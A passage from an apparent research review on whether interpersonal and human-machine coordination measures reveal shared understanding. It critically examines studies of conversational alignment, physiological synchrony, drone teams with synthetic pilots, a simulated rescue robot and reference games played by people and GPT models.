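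Rothwell, Shalin and Romigh (2017), in *Quantitative Models of Human-Human Conversational Grounding Processes*, repeated Fusaroli and Tylén's comparison of alignment and synergy with a harder task. Two people in separate rooms saw the same overhead map with 12 numbered buildings. Each had street-level photographs of six of the buildings, taken from different viewpoints, and had to label each photograph with its building's number. A trial ended only when every label was correct, so the researchers measured performance by completion time. Five pairs completed eight trials each.

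Synergy again predicted completion time better than alignment did. Synergy, measured as repeated word sequences in the conversation as a whole, explained 66% of the variance, while alignment, measured as sequences that one partner picked up from the other, explained 14%. When the researchers measured repetition in groups of three letters, the figures were 76% and 32%. After they accounted for differences between teams, synergy explained a further 30% of the variance and alignment a non-significant 4%.

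The ranking of the two theories replicated, but the size of the synergy effect is doubtful. Slow trials probably produced longer transcripts, and text length affects how often and in what patterns words recur, so the scores may partly have measured how long the trial lasted. The self-consistency control, which measures how much a single speaker repeated their own words, supports this suspicion. It explained 51% of the variance, compared with 1% in Fusaroli and Tylén's experiment.

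Counting words that express agreement or certainty, such as "okay" and "always", is much simpler and also worked well. These counts explained 43% of the variance, three times as much as word-level alignment did. Rothwell and colleagues used these words as signs that partners were explicitly managing their understanding. The synergy measure accounted for the effect of these counts, so part of what it measures may be ordinary grounding.

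In Norman and colleagues' study, pairs of children solved a problem together and took tests before and after. The researchers recorded when one child first used a task-related expression, when the other took it up, and whether children acted on their partner's instructions. All pairs aligned to some degree, regardless of how well they did or how much they learned, but the better-performing pairs aligned sooner, a difference that a score for total alignment could miss.

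### Movement, physiology and brain activity

Psychotherapy offers a relatively large body of research on movement. *Facilitating dyadic synchrony in psychotherapy sessions* reviews 17 studies that relate synchrony between therapist and client to the results of therapy. In Ramseyer and Tschacher's sample of 70 pairs, synchrony in head movement was related to how successful patients considered their therapy when it ended, but not to ratings of the individual session. Synchrony in upper-body movement was related only to the session ratings. Saying that synchrony "predicts" the results of therapy can therefore be misleading, because the relationship depends on which movement and which result are measured.

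The researchers call this reanalysis of an existing dataset exploratory. They report only patients' retrospective judgments of success because questionnaires comparing patients before and after therapy showed weaker links. More than half of the sessions came from the final phase of therapy, so some patients may have moved more in time with their therapists because the therapy had already worked.

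*Interpersonal Synchronization of Autonomic Physiology via Mere Visual Contact* (Koul and Novembre, 2026) combined two datasets from 38 pairs, mostly friends, who sat opposite each other for two minutes at a time without talking or gesturing. In half the trials, a screen blocked their view. When they could see each other, their heart rate, skin conductance, breathing and pupil size were all more synchronized than in pseudo-pairs, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. With the screen in place, none of the four measures was more synchronized than in pseudo-pairs.

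The correlations were mostly tiny, averaging 0.05 for heart rate and 0.02 for breathing. Skin conductance correlations averaged 0.3 when the partners could see each other and 0.4 when a screen blocked their view. That difference wasn't significant, and only the pairs who could see each other beat the baseline, so the higher average doesn't show that the screen increased synchrony.

Movement and smiling also exceeded the pseudo-pair baseline, but eye contact didn't do so significantly (p = 0.15). This doesn't contradict the research on conversation, where partners had something to look at and talk about.

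The other physiological results are less encouraging. Rousis and colleagues found no synchrony above the baseline in 102 mothers and their children, and Boukarras and colleagues found no relation between physiological synchrony and joint performance. *People in close proximity to each other synchronize their heart rates* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 2026 study of people on group trips to New York. The study found more heart-rate synchrony among familiar people who were close together and attending to the same things. An observer could infer little from this synchrony about what those people understood. *Correlates of interpersonal physiological synchrony and sources of empirical heterogeneity* (2026), a review focused on work from 2020 to 2024, concludes that the psychological meaning of physiological synchrony "remains ambiguous" after decades of research.

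Effects look far larger in research on brain activity. *Cooperative Behavior Evokes Interbrain Synchrony in the Prefrontal and Temporoparietal Cortex* pools 13 studies that recorded two brains at once, using near-infrared light to detect changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Synchrony was nearly two standard deviations higher during cooperation than in non-cooperative conditions (Hedges' *g* = 1.98).

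That average conceals enormous differences between studies. The variance of the true effects, τ², was 1.29, and the standard error of the average was about 0.26. These figures give a range in which the true effect in a new, similar study should fall 95% of the time:

$$\bar{g} \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2} = 1.98 \pm 2.09\sqrt{1.29 + 0.07}$$

The range is about −0.5 to 4.4, so a new study could easily find a huge effect or none. A test for publication bias showed that less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when small studies with weak results stay unpublished. A method that fills in missing studies left the average unchanged, but neither check is reliable when results vary this much. The comparison is also confounded, because cooperating changes what both people do as well as how they relate to each other.

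It is also unclear how closely brain, physiological and behavioural synchrony are related. *Multimodal interpersonal synchrony* (2025), a systematic review and meta-analysis, found inconsistent results, so a finding about one kind of synchrony can't be assumed to hold for another.

### Experiments that impose synchrony

In another large body of research, experimenters impose synchrony and then measure how people feel about or treat each other. For example, they have participants walk in step or tap to the same beat, or they brush two people's cheeks at the same moment. Rennung and Göritz pooled 60 such experiments in *Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony* (2016). Synchrony improved attitudes such as liking (*g* = 0.49) and increased behaviour such as helping and cooperation (*g* = 0.45). An effect of 0.45 means that a random person from the synchrony group has about a 62% chance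 of being more helpful than a random person from the control group.

The effect on behaviour was larger by 0.52 when experimenters knew the hypothesis or which condition participants were in. In the nine experiments where they knew neither, it was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on attitudes remained.

Small experiments also produced larger effects. The simple average of the effects that Rennung and Göritz list is 0.69 for the 25 experiments with fewer than 40 participants and 0.31 for the nine with more than 100. Publication bias could explain this pattern, but so could differences in design. Many of the small experiments used touch and compared each person with themselves, while most of the large ones used movement and compared separate groups.

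Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, argue that expectations may explain much of synchrony's effect on prosocial behavior. They cite two replications of a well-known experiment. The experimenters in these replications did not know participants' conditions, and synchrony increased neither cooperation nor trust.

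In a preregistered survey, Atwood and colleagues gave 216 people a description of another experiment, which they had not taken part in, where groups walked either in step or normally. The respondents predicted that walking in step would make people feel more connected and trusting, but not happier. The original experiment had found the same pattern, with effects of about the same size. This doesn't prove that expectations caused the original result, because the respondents may have been right about how synchrony feels.

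Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023) reply in *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect* with studies that excluded experimenter expectancy and still found an effect, and with research on infants. The infant studies answer the survey better, since infants probably have no expectations about the effects of walking in step. Adult participants can still notice that they are moving together even when experimenters don't know the condition, so the participants' expectations could explain the remaining effect on attitudes.

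It is also unclear whether synchrony itself causes the effect. In *Synchronous and anti-phase drumming elicit similar prosocial behavior ratings*, drumming at the same time and drumming alternately received similar ratings, and both were rated much higher than drumming alone on whether the drummers seemed to cooperate. In an experiment that compares synchrony only with being alone, an apparent effect of synchrony may therefore come from doing something together.

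Even if all these effects were real, they would not justify inferring understanding from coordination. They show how liking and helping change when an experimenter makes people move together, but an observer of a working pair needs to know whether spontaneous coordination reflects what the partners understand. Tourunen, Tschacher and colleagues (2026), in *New horizons in human bonds*, note that researchers have also linked synchrony to conformity and to obedience in carrying out destructive acts. A partner who conforms is more likely to go along with a mistake.

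### Prediction in new pairs

A correlation calculated from one sample usually overstates how well the same equation would work in another, because the equation also fits accidents of the first sample. A formula attributed to the statistician Charles Stein estimates the loss. For *n* pairs and *p* predictors, the share of variance that the equation would explain in new pairs is roughly

$$R^2_{\text{new}} \approx 1 - \frac{(n-2)(n+1)}{n(n-p-2)}\left(1 - R^2_{\text{adj}}\right)$$

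where the last term uses the variance explained after correction for the number of predictors. Richardson and Dale's 14% becomes 12% after that correction and about 8% in new pairs. Fusaroli and Tylén's six synergy predictors, fitted to only 16 pairs, drop from 65% to about 35%. Their six alignment predictors drop from 30% to below zero, which means that guessing the average for every new pair would work better.

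These estimates are generous, because the formula assumes independent pairs and predictors chosen in advance. It can't be used on Rothwell and colleagues' results, since their 40 trials came from only five teams. They would need to fit the equation to four teams and predict the fifth team's results, and preferably recruit more teams.

Reitter and Moore's Map Task model predicted success in dialogues held out from training. But each Map Task speaker took part in four dialogues, so some speakers in the held-out dialogues may also have appeared in the training data.

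### How much of the record concerns understanding

Only a small part of this research measures comprehension. Of Rennung and Göritz's 60 experiments, six measured attention to the other person, which can include remembering what they said. The rest measured only outcomes such as liking, closeness, conformity, cooperation and helping. Healey and colleagues did not measure an outcome, and Koul and Novembre's silent pairs had no task to understand.

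The most relevant studies checked people's answers or actions against a correct result: Richardson and Dale's comprehension questions, the routes in the Map Task, Rothwell and colleagues' photographs and the children's learning tests. Each used a different measure of coordination and a different task, so they aren't replications of one another.

A pair can also reach a correct result without shared understanding. Norman and colleagues point out that students can fail at a task and still learn from it, or succeed without learning. One child may work out the solution while the other follows instructions, and a measure that counts followed instructions as alignment would give that pair a high score.

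## Teams with synthetic pilots and robots

Experiments that put a machine on a team are a first test of whether coordination still indicates shared understanding when one partner isn't human. But many of them are Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the machine.

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir and their colleagues in Arizona ran three such experiments with a simulated reconnaissance drone. A navigator plans the route, a pilot flies the aircraft, and a photographer takes pictures of ground targets. They communicate only by text chat. For each target, the navigator sends the altitude and speed limits, the pilot and photographer agree on settings that suit the camera, and the photographer reports whether the picture was good. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes. Each member has information that the others need, so a team that exchanges it too late misses its targets.

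### Believing that the pilot is a machine

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes an experiment with 20 teams, each with a pilot who sat in a separate room. In ten teams, the researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was a computer program. In the other ten, the control teams, they said the pilot was a person at another location. All 20 pilots were ordinary participants, so the two groups of teams differed only in what the navigator and photographer believed about the pilot.

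Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2018) report in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* that navigators and photographers who thought their pilot was synthetic rated the pilot as a better teammate, but their teams planned less and performed worse than the control teams. The researchers suggest that the belief alone made it harder to anticipate what teammates would need.

The researchers compared communication patterns by recording whether each member had sent a message in each minute of a mission. They then used joint recurrence, which counts two minutes as a match if each of the three members was in the same state in both. Determinism was 77.6% in an example team with a supposedly synthetic pilot and 46% in an example control team. The researchers took the higher figure as a sign of more rigid communication, and they found that communication was generally more stable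 in teams with a supposedly synthetic pilot.

Both example teams performed well, so the contrast between them doesn't link determinism to success. It doesn't necessarily show a difference in rigidity either. Suppose each member sends at least one message in a given minute with probability *q*, regardless of what anyone else does or what happened before. The chance that two minutes match, *r*, and the expected determinism are then roughly

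$$r = \left(q^2 + (1-q)^2\right)^3, \qquad DET \approx 1-(1-r)^2$$

if a line must contain at least two dots. With *q* = 0.77, determinism is about 47%, and with *q* = 0.89 it is about 77%. These are calculated values, not data, but they show that two teams with no communication pattern at all could produce almost the same contrast if one simply wrote in more of the minutes.

Teams with a supposedly synthetic pilot sent an average of about 109 messages per mission, and control teams sent about 102. This small difference probably doesn't explain the group result. How evenly members spread their messages over the mission could still matter, because ten messages in one minute count the same as one.

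The result also depends on the analysis. Cooke and colleagues applied recurrence analysis to the sequence of senders and receivers and found no significant difference between the groups in recurrence rate (p = 0.98) or determinism (p = 0.23). The performance difference depends on the measure too. Average mission scores were nearly identical, 259 for the control teams and 256 for the others, but the control teams did better on target processing efficiency, which reflects how quickly a team gets a good picture once it has reached a target.

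The experiment also included a more direct measure of understanding. Each member rated how closely pairs of terms such as "altitude" and "shutter speed" were related, and the researchers compared the resulting concept networks between teammates and with a reference network. Neither the similarity nor the accuracy of the networks differed significantly between the groups. The researchers had to discard some of the ratings because of a mistake in the list of terms, and the test measured general knowledge of the task, not awareness of what was happening. Still, people's expectations of a machine apparently changed how they communicated without detectably changing what they knew. Scores that are normal for people who know their teammates are human may therefore be the wrong standard for a team with an AI.

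### A software pilot

The next experiment used a real synthetic pilot. The researchers' collaborators at the US Air Force Research Laboratory had built it with ACT-R, a software framework that models human memory and skill. The program had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Ten teams flew with it, ten with an inexperienced participant as pilot, and ten with an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time.

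| | Software pilot | Inexperienced pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Status updates sent by the team | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Determinism in one example team | 52% | 34% | 47% |

The maximum for each of the three scores is 1,000. Teams with the expert pilot did best on all of them. Mission scores did not differ significantly between teams with the software pilot and teams with inexperienced pilots, but teams with the software pilot processed targets less efficiently.

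The software pilot had scored 889 in earlier tests with simple simulated teammates, better than the average human pilot. With people, it scored only 608. It could fly the aircraft, but it was worse at getting the information it needed from people at the right time. Its teams repeated requests more often than teams with a human pilot and, unlike them, didn't learn to ask fewer questions as the missions went on.

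The program also had trouble with ordinary language, so the researchers gave participants templates for their messages. It sometimes stopped responding even when its teammates wrote correctly and on time. This left four missions without a usable score, so the researchers estimated the missing values statistically.

In the example team with the software pilot, determinism tended to be high when all three members were silent, as they were between about the 30th and 35th minutes. Shared silence counts as a match, so the same pattern could come from a well-practised team with nothing to discuss or from two people waiting for a program that has stopped answering.

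### Why the best score was in the middle

The researchers described the teams with the software pilot as rigid, those with the inexperienced pilot as unstable, and those with the expert as metastable, meaning that they had recognisable patterns but could leave them when necessary. The metastable teams performed best and overcame more unexpected problems than the other teams, such as a new target appearing during the mission.

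Demir, Cooke and Amazeen (2018), in *A conceptual model of team dynamical behaviors and performance in human-autonomy teaming*, combined the drone results with those of human pairs who searched for victims in the video game Minecraft. They propose that performance rises with stability up to a point and then falls. This makes sense for the drone task. Without a routine, a team has to work out who needs what at every target. But if it can't depart from its routine, it may keep waiting for the usual message when nobody can send it because a display has failed. David et al. (2026) similarly argue that teams adapt to disruption partly by reorganising how they coordinate.

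If the model is right, more coordination is not always better, as with alignment in some human pairs. A rise in determinism would be a good sign in an unstable team but a bad one in a team that is already at its best. An observer would need to know the optimum, and 47% in one team with an expert pilot isn't a general target. Even for the same team, recording messages every ten seconds instead of every minute would create many more silent intervals and change the score.

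The three groups also had different kinds of pilot, which weakens the evidence for an optimal level of stability. The expert pilot followed a script for when to ask for information, which would both make communication moderately regular and help the team photograph its targets. Pooling the groups could then produce an inverted U between stability and performance even if stability made no difference among teams with the same kind of pilot. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the stability of communication while keeping the pilot's skill constant.

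Demir, Cooke and Amazeen also predict that teams will move toward the optimum as autonomous agents become more flexible. Teammates would no longer have to use templates with a pilot that understands ordinary language, so the rigidity of these teams may be due more to the software of the time than to machines in general.

### Misunderstandings on a schedule

In the third experiment, reported in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues analysed 22 teams that each flew ten missions. A trained experimenter imitated the earlier software pilot, including its limited language. The researchers deliberately introduced failures at certain targets. In some cases, part of a display went blank. In others, the experimenter pretended to misunderstand by repeatedly asking for information a teammate had already sent, misinterpreting the required altitude and speed, or flying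 off before the photographer had enough time to take the picture.

Most studies of coordination can't determine when a misunderstanding started, but here the researchers chose the time in advance. To measure how varied the team's behaviour was, they calculated entropy over a sliding two-minute window, using signals from the messages, the controls and the aircraft. Entropy here describes how varied the states of the whole system are, not the lengths of lines on a plot. It is zero if nothing changes and higher when the system moves through many different states.

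Entropy was higher during failures than during routine flight. The time a team took to reach its most extreme values was related to its target processing efficiency. Grimm and colleagues tested 192 correlations in this experiment, so about ten would be significant at the 5% level by chance if the tests were independent and nothing was related. But they also found consistent correlations with target processing efficiency in a second experiment, which makes chance less likely to explain them. The correlations with mission scores were less consistent.

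The rise in entropy is harder to interpret, because the measure may react to a fault, a misunderstanding or the team's attempt at repair. If the pilot's altitude display goes blank, the pilot has to ask a teammate for the altitude, which adds variety even if everyone understands the problem. If the pilot keeps repeating a question, the repeated messages can change the measure before either teammate notices a problem.

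Two teams from the final mission illustrate the difficulty. One, with 48% determinism, overcame a display failure, a pilot failure and a simulated cyberattack, and its members wrote more during each. The other, with 54% determinism, overcame only the display failure, and its navigator sent nothing while the pilot was failing. The navigator's silence was more informative than the six-point difference in determinism, but only because the researchers knew there was a problem to discuss.

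### A rescue robot that explains itself

The search-and-rescue study by Demir and colleagues measured more directly what people knew about their surroundings. Sixty participants each completed two 20-minute missions with a robot in a collapsed building simulated in Minecraft. They watched the robot's video feed and used a floor plan from before the collapse to mark where victims were and which parts of the building had changed.

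The researchers measured shared situation awareness as the percentage of collapses and new openings that the participant marked correctly. They measured performance as the percentage of victims whose location and condition the participant identified correctly. Despite its name, the awareness score measured only what the participant knew. It didn't measure what the robot knew or whether either partner knew what the other knew.

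The study had four groups of 15 participants. In one, the robot explained every departure from its planned route. In another, it explained them only on request. A third group's robot also explained them only on request, but the researchers had trained these participants to ask it questions. In the last group, the robot acknowledged requests for explanations but never answered them.

A higher recurrence rate was associated with lower shared situation awareness (standardised coefficient −0.23) but higher performance (0.27). After adjustment for the number of predictors, the full models explained 9.4% of the variance in awareness and 5.3% in performance. Demir and colleagues suggest that locating victims was fairly routine and benefited from repeated patterns, whereas tracking changes to the building depended more on explanations.

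The same score was therefore a good sign for one part of the mission and a bad sign for the other. A person could record the victims correctly while losing track of which corridors were still open. That gap would be dangerous for a rescue team about to enter the building, yet it would raise the score on a measure calibrated on the number of victims found.

The recurrence rate was also weakly related to awareness. After controlling for the number of explanations, it explained about 4.5% of the variance in awareness, a correlation of about 0.21. By the formula that gave 62% for Richardson and Dale's gaze measure, an observer using the recurrence rate would correctly place about 57% of missions in the upper or lower half for awareness.

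### What the recurrence rate measured

Demir and colleagues interpret a high recurrence rate as a tendency to return to the same communication pattern. But the series recorded only who sent each message, so the rate depends on how evenly the partners split the messages, not on the order they were sent in. The rate is 50% when both partners send the same number of messages, 58% when the split is 70 to 30, and 68% when it is 80 to 20.

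Suppose a person sends 15 messages and the robot sends 30. The recurrence rate is about 56%. If the robot adds six explanations and the person still sends 15 messages, the rate rises to about 58%, even though neither answers faster, takes turns differently or repeats a sequence more often. Demir and colleagues don't report this calculation, but it follows from the way they coded the messages.

The recurrence rate was higher when the robot always explained itself than when it never did or when the researchers had trained participants to ask questions. Demir and colleagues attribute this difference to stronger coupling, but the robot's share of the messages could also explain it. If the robot already sent most of the messages, volunteering explanations would increase its share and raise the rate, while extra questions from the participant would make the shares more equal and lower the rate.

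The negative relation with awareness could have a similarly simple cause. Among missions with the same number of explanations, a higher rate means one partner dominated the chat more. If that partner was usually the robot, people who asked less may have known less about the building. This would be useful to know, but an observer could learn it by counting messages, without analyzing coordination over time.

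The number of explanations matters for interpreting the score. Participants whose robot always explained itself had both a higher recurrence rate and better awareness than those trained to ask questions. But across all missions, a higher rate went with worse awareness after controlling for the explanations. An observer who had only a list of senders couldn't tell which messages contained explanations, so they could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

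### How stable the regression results are

Demir and colleagues chose their predictors by stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables until the model stops improving by a chosen criterion. The usual significance tests are valid only if researchers choose the model before seeing the data. Because Demir and colleagues searched through several measures and their squared values, their p-values are too small, and the selected model will probably predict less accurately for new teams than for the teams they studied.

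A single mission determined which measure the performance model included. The model originally included entropy and explained 7.4% of the variance. When the researchers removed one extreme mission out of 120, the procedure replaced entropy with determinism, which was not a significant predictor, and the variance explained fell to 5.3%. The model's selection is therefore weak evidence of which measure an observer should use elsewhere.

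The strongest predictor in the final performance model was the longest repeated sequence, which was associated with worse performance (−0.40). But longer chat logs allow longer sequences. If partners strictly alternate, their longest repeated sequence is 38 messages after 40 messages and 58 after 60. Some of the association could therefore reflect how much the partners wrote, since writing might have taken time away from finding victims.

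The regressions also treated the 120 missions as independent, although each participant completed two. If every participant had gotten the same results both times, there would be only 60 independent observations. The standard errors would then be about 1.4 times as large, and the p-values for the recurrence rate would rise from about 0.02 to about 0.09 for awareness and 0.10 for performance. Participants' results were surely not that similar across missions, so the correct values probably lie in between. A model that accounted for repeated missions, tested on participants whose data were not used to fit it, would produce more reliable results.

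### Which machines were people

Only one of the four experiments used a machine as the synthetic teammate.

| Experiment | Who or what played the synthetic teammate |
|---|---|
| Drone teams with different beliefs about the pilot | An ordinary participant |
| Drone teams with three kinds of pilot | An ACT-R program, in ten of the 30 teams |
| Drone teams with planned failures | A trained experimenter |
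| Search and rescue | A trained researcher with scripted replies |

In a keynote presentation, Cooke argues that Wizard of Oz studies let the needs of human-machine teams guide the development of autonomous systems. Researchers can test how people respond to a robot that volunteers explanations before anyone builds one, and they can make a pilot fail in the same way for every team.

They are much less suited to testing whether coordination shows that a machine understands. The rescue robot's replies came from a researcher who could follow the task and understand questions that the script didn't allow them to answer. When the robot wrote that it was unable to help, the script limited its reply, and the researcher may still have understood the question. An AI may instead express more than it understands, as GPT-5.2 did when it fluently described the wrong basket, so results from the scripted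 robot may not apply to it.

The planned pilot failures had a similar limitation. The experimenter knew the correct altitude and pretended not to, so the failure began and ended on schedule. A real system might misinterpret only some messages, or it might correct itself without any signal to its teammates. Its errors could also depend on how its teammates phrased their instructions, and a script doesn't reproduce that link between the two sides' behaviour.

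It is unclear how firmly participants believed that the pilot was synthetic. In the first drone experiment, 90% of navigators and photographers with a supposedly synthetic pilot said afterwards that they had suspected the pilot was human. Cooke and colleagues point out that the question, which asked whether they had suspected this at any time, may itself have revealed the deception. If some participants did suspect a human during the experiment, it may have underestimated how much believing the pilot is synthetic changes behaviour.

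The Wizard of Oz results therefore mainly show how people act when they think their partner is a machine, or when their partner can say only a few things. The ACT-R pilot was a real machine, but the evidence comes from ten teams, and the program needed message templates and sometimes stopped responding. None of the four experiments tested whether a coordination score could distinguish a machine that understood the task from one that behaved similarly without understanding it.

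### Moving with a robot

Coordination with a robot also involves movement. *Quantifying Movement Coordination in Human-Robot Interaction* (Weiss, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) studied people working with robots on an assembly task in virtual reality. The partners either took turns or worked at the same time, and the researchers analysed their movements with recurrence and cross-recurrence measures.

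Taking turns made coordination more predictable. Working at the same time was less stable at first but became more efficient as people adapted. Robots with human-like features, such as the two-armed robot Baxter, made coordination smoother and more stable, but they didn't consistently help people finish faster. People worked faster with less human-like robots, even though their coordination was initially worse.

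Some of the predictability in the turn-taking condition probably came from the rules, which required one partner to wait for the other. A robot's appearance could also affect how comfortable people feel moving near it without changing what either partner knows about the assembly. Speed doesn't show shared understanding, since a person can work quickly beside a robot by learning when its arm will be out of the way.

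Randomizing the timing of a robot's glances, pauses and reaches could show that the robot influences the person. To test for shared understanding, researchers would also have to vary what the robot is preparing to do, for example by having it prepare for the wrong step. A robot that handed over the wrong part with perfect timing could still get an excellent movement score for the handover.

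## Conversations with language models

Unlike the scripted robots, a language model can hold an open conversation without a hidden person operating it. Researchers have mostly studied these conversations with reference games like the basket task, where they can check whether pairs that reuse more words also make fewer mistakes.

### People with people, models with models

Jones and colleagues used tangrams, abstract figures made of a few geometric shapes. Each pair worked through the same ten figures five times, swapping the roles of director and matcher after every figure. The matcher had to choose a figure based on a single description, without asking questions. Both partners then saw which figure the director had meant and which one the matcher had picked. The pairs were either two people, a person and GPT-5, or two copies of GPT-5.

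| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description | Overlap with the previous block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, about twice the human figure at the end |

Overlap and accuracy rose together in all three groups, but the same overlap score corresponded to different levels of accuracy in different groups. Human pairs and mixed pairs both began with an overlap of about 0.23, yet the human pairs started at 81% accuracy and the mixed pairs at 54%. An observer who had learned to predict accuracy from overlap by studying human pairs would have greatly overestimated the accuracy of the mixed pairs.

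In mixed pairs, people mostly compared the figures to things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 listed shapes and angles. The researchers classified 68% of the descriptions in human pairs as analogies, compared with 5% in AI pairs. People in mixed pairs often proposed a short name that GPT-5 then didn't use.

GPT-5 also seemed to reuse its wording with human partners regardless of whether it had worked. A director should reuse more words after the matcher finds the right figure than after a failure, because a convention is only worth keeping if it works. People did this with both kinds of partner, and GPT-5 did it when the matcher was another copy of GPT-5. When the matcher was a person, the researchers found no reliable difference in GPT-5's reuse (p = 0.307). The analysis was exploratory, and this result doesn't prove that there was no difference. If it holds up, overlap is a poor guide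 to shared understanding in conversations between a person and an AI, which is where an observer would want to use it, because the AI's repetition doesn't depend on whether the person understood.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Messages in these mixed pairs were about as short as in human pairs, and 59% of the participants thought their partner was a person. Reuse now depended on earlier success. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the original instructions (p = 0.04), but overlap did not rise significantly, and human pairs still scored much higher on both. Pairs of GPT-5 models with the same instructions wrote short, consistent messages and were very accurate.

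Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need a similar way of interpreting the figures before they can build conventions. Two copies of the same model share one from the start. If one copy calls a figure "leaping dancer", the other copy is likely to see a dancer in the same figure, while a person may see the dancer in the figure next to it.

This predicts that two different models should also have trouble, and some follow-up runs by Zeng and colleagues fit the prediction. When they paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the basket task, accuracy fell to 50% by the fourth round, whichever model directed. In pairs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy never rose above 63%. But they ran each combination only once or twice, and the pairs with Claude had already scored just 25% and 33% in the first round, before any convention could have formed. Since the researchers had developed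 their instructions on OpenAI's models, the poor results may have come more from the set-up than from how the models saw the baskets.

### Two experiments that point in opposite directions

The main basket experiment had 89 pairs: 32 of two people, 18 of two GPT-5.2 models, 22 in which a person directed GPT-5.2, and 17 in which GPT-5.2 directed a person. Human pairs improved from 80% to over 90% in four rounds. AI pairs fell steadily from 92% to 90%, 84%, and then 77%, whereas Jones and colleagues' AI pairs became nearly perfect.

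Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The tangram players got feedback after every choice, while the basket players got it only at the end of a round. Tangram partners swapped roles, and basket partners kept theirs. GPT-5 ran with a "low" reasoning setting and GPT-5.2 with "none". Zeng and colleagues chose that setting because people dislike long pauses in conversation.

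Researchers from both teams investigated this together in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 new sessions of the basket task with pairs of GPT-5.2 or pairs of the newer GPT-5.5. In half the sessions, they asked the model to be "concise but informative", using instructions like those in the original basket experiment. In the other half, they bluntly told it to cut down to one or two words in later rounds.

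With the milder instructions, both models stayed wordy. GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,250 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710. The blunt instructions cut these totals by 63% and 76%, respectively. The follow-up concludes that the earlier studies disagreed because their instructions differed in style.

That is convincing for message length but not for accuracy. In the tangram game, AI pairs reached 99% accuracy with their original instructions, even though their messages hardly got shorter. In the follow-up, accuracy was high under both kinds of instructions, including the mild ones under which it had fallen to 77% in the original basket experiment. Something else must have prevented the decline, and it can't have been role switching, because partners in the follow-up kept their roles throughout.

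Memory is a better candidate. In the original experiment, GPT-5.2 had the old messages but not the old pictures, so it couldn't look up which basket a phrase like "deep rounded bucket" referred to. The follow-up kept the old pictures in the model's input, with correct placements marked in green and wrong ones in red.

The original instructions also misled the model by saying that feedback from previous rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although the same twelve came back each time in a new order. Taken literally, this gave the model little reason to rely on earlier descriptions. The follow-up's instructions say that the same baskets return. Because the researchers changed the pictures, the feedback and the wording at once, nobody can tell which change mattered most.

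The reasoning setting may also have contributed. Zeng and colleagues tried low, medium and high reasoning in the original task, again with no more than two runs each, and got 92%, 92% and 100% accuracy in the last round. They saw no sign of common ground because accuracy didn't improve steadily from round to round, but a pair that gets eleven or twelve of the twelve baskets right in the first round has no room to improve steadily. If reasoning made no difference and each basket still had a 77% chance of being right, a single run would get eleven or more right about one time in five, so it would be surprising for all three settings to do so. The errors within a run probably aren't independent, which weakens this evidence.

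So the decline in the original experiment was probably due more to limits on what GPT-5.2 could see and remember than to a general inability of language models to build on earlier rounds. The decline is still useful for judging overlap as a measure, because the AI pairs lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy between the first repetition and the last round, and overlap did not reflect this.

### Short descriptions by order

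GPT-5.5 with the blunt instructions behaved most like human pairs. Its descriptions shrank from about five words per basket to fewer than three, as in "bunny red eye", and their overlap with earlier rounds reached 1.00. In the last round, ten pairs misplaced only three of 120 baskets (97.5% correct). GPT-5.2 pairs with the same instructions misplaced nine of 120.

Some of the less accurate sessions settled on a label that was stable but too vague. Repeating "dark round basket" doesn't help the matcher when several baskets are dark and round. When human pairs keep a short label for several rounds, it is usually because the matcher could use it. In these sessions the labels were short because the instructions required it, so Zeng and colleagues warn against treating such labels as evidence of common ground.

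In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, instructing the model to be brief made pairs of a person and a model resemble human pairs in length but not in accuracy. An instruction to be brief does not specify which words the model's partner can do without.

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) describes a speaker model that practised with a simulated listener. The listener was trained to estimate where a person would look while hearing a description. These estimates served as rewards, so the speaker learned from how a description guided the listener as well as from the final choice. With human listeners, success rose from 75.2% to as much as 80.0%, while the average description fell from 15.4 words to 4.0. Message length alone wouldn't distinguish a model that was told to be brief from one that wrote equally short messages because they had guided listeners well in training.

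### Would a stranger have matched as well?

Two copies of the same model share a vocabulary before they start talking, so researchers need pseudo-pairs to find out how much of their overlap comes from working together. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) built pseudo-pairs from another tangram game, using 45 pairs of GPT-5 models and recordings of 42 human pairs. Each pseudo-pair combined rounds from two different pairs who had described the same figure at a similar stage of the game, usually successfully.

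The researchers counted the turns that contained at least one expression both partners had used. Among people, about one turn in five did in real pairs, and hardly any did in pseudo-pairs. Among GPT-5 models, the average was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in pseudo-pairs, so two copies of GPT-5 shared expressions just as often when they had never interacted.

This measure has a problem with length, though. GPT-5's turns averaged 59 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the human ones 7. Suppose that every token has the same small chance of belonging to a shared expression, and that this chance is the same for models and people. If 20% of 7-token turns contain a match, the share of 59-token turns that do is

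$$1 - 0.8^{59/7} \approx 0.85$$

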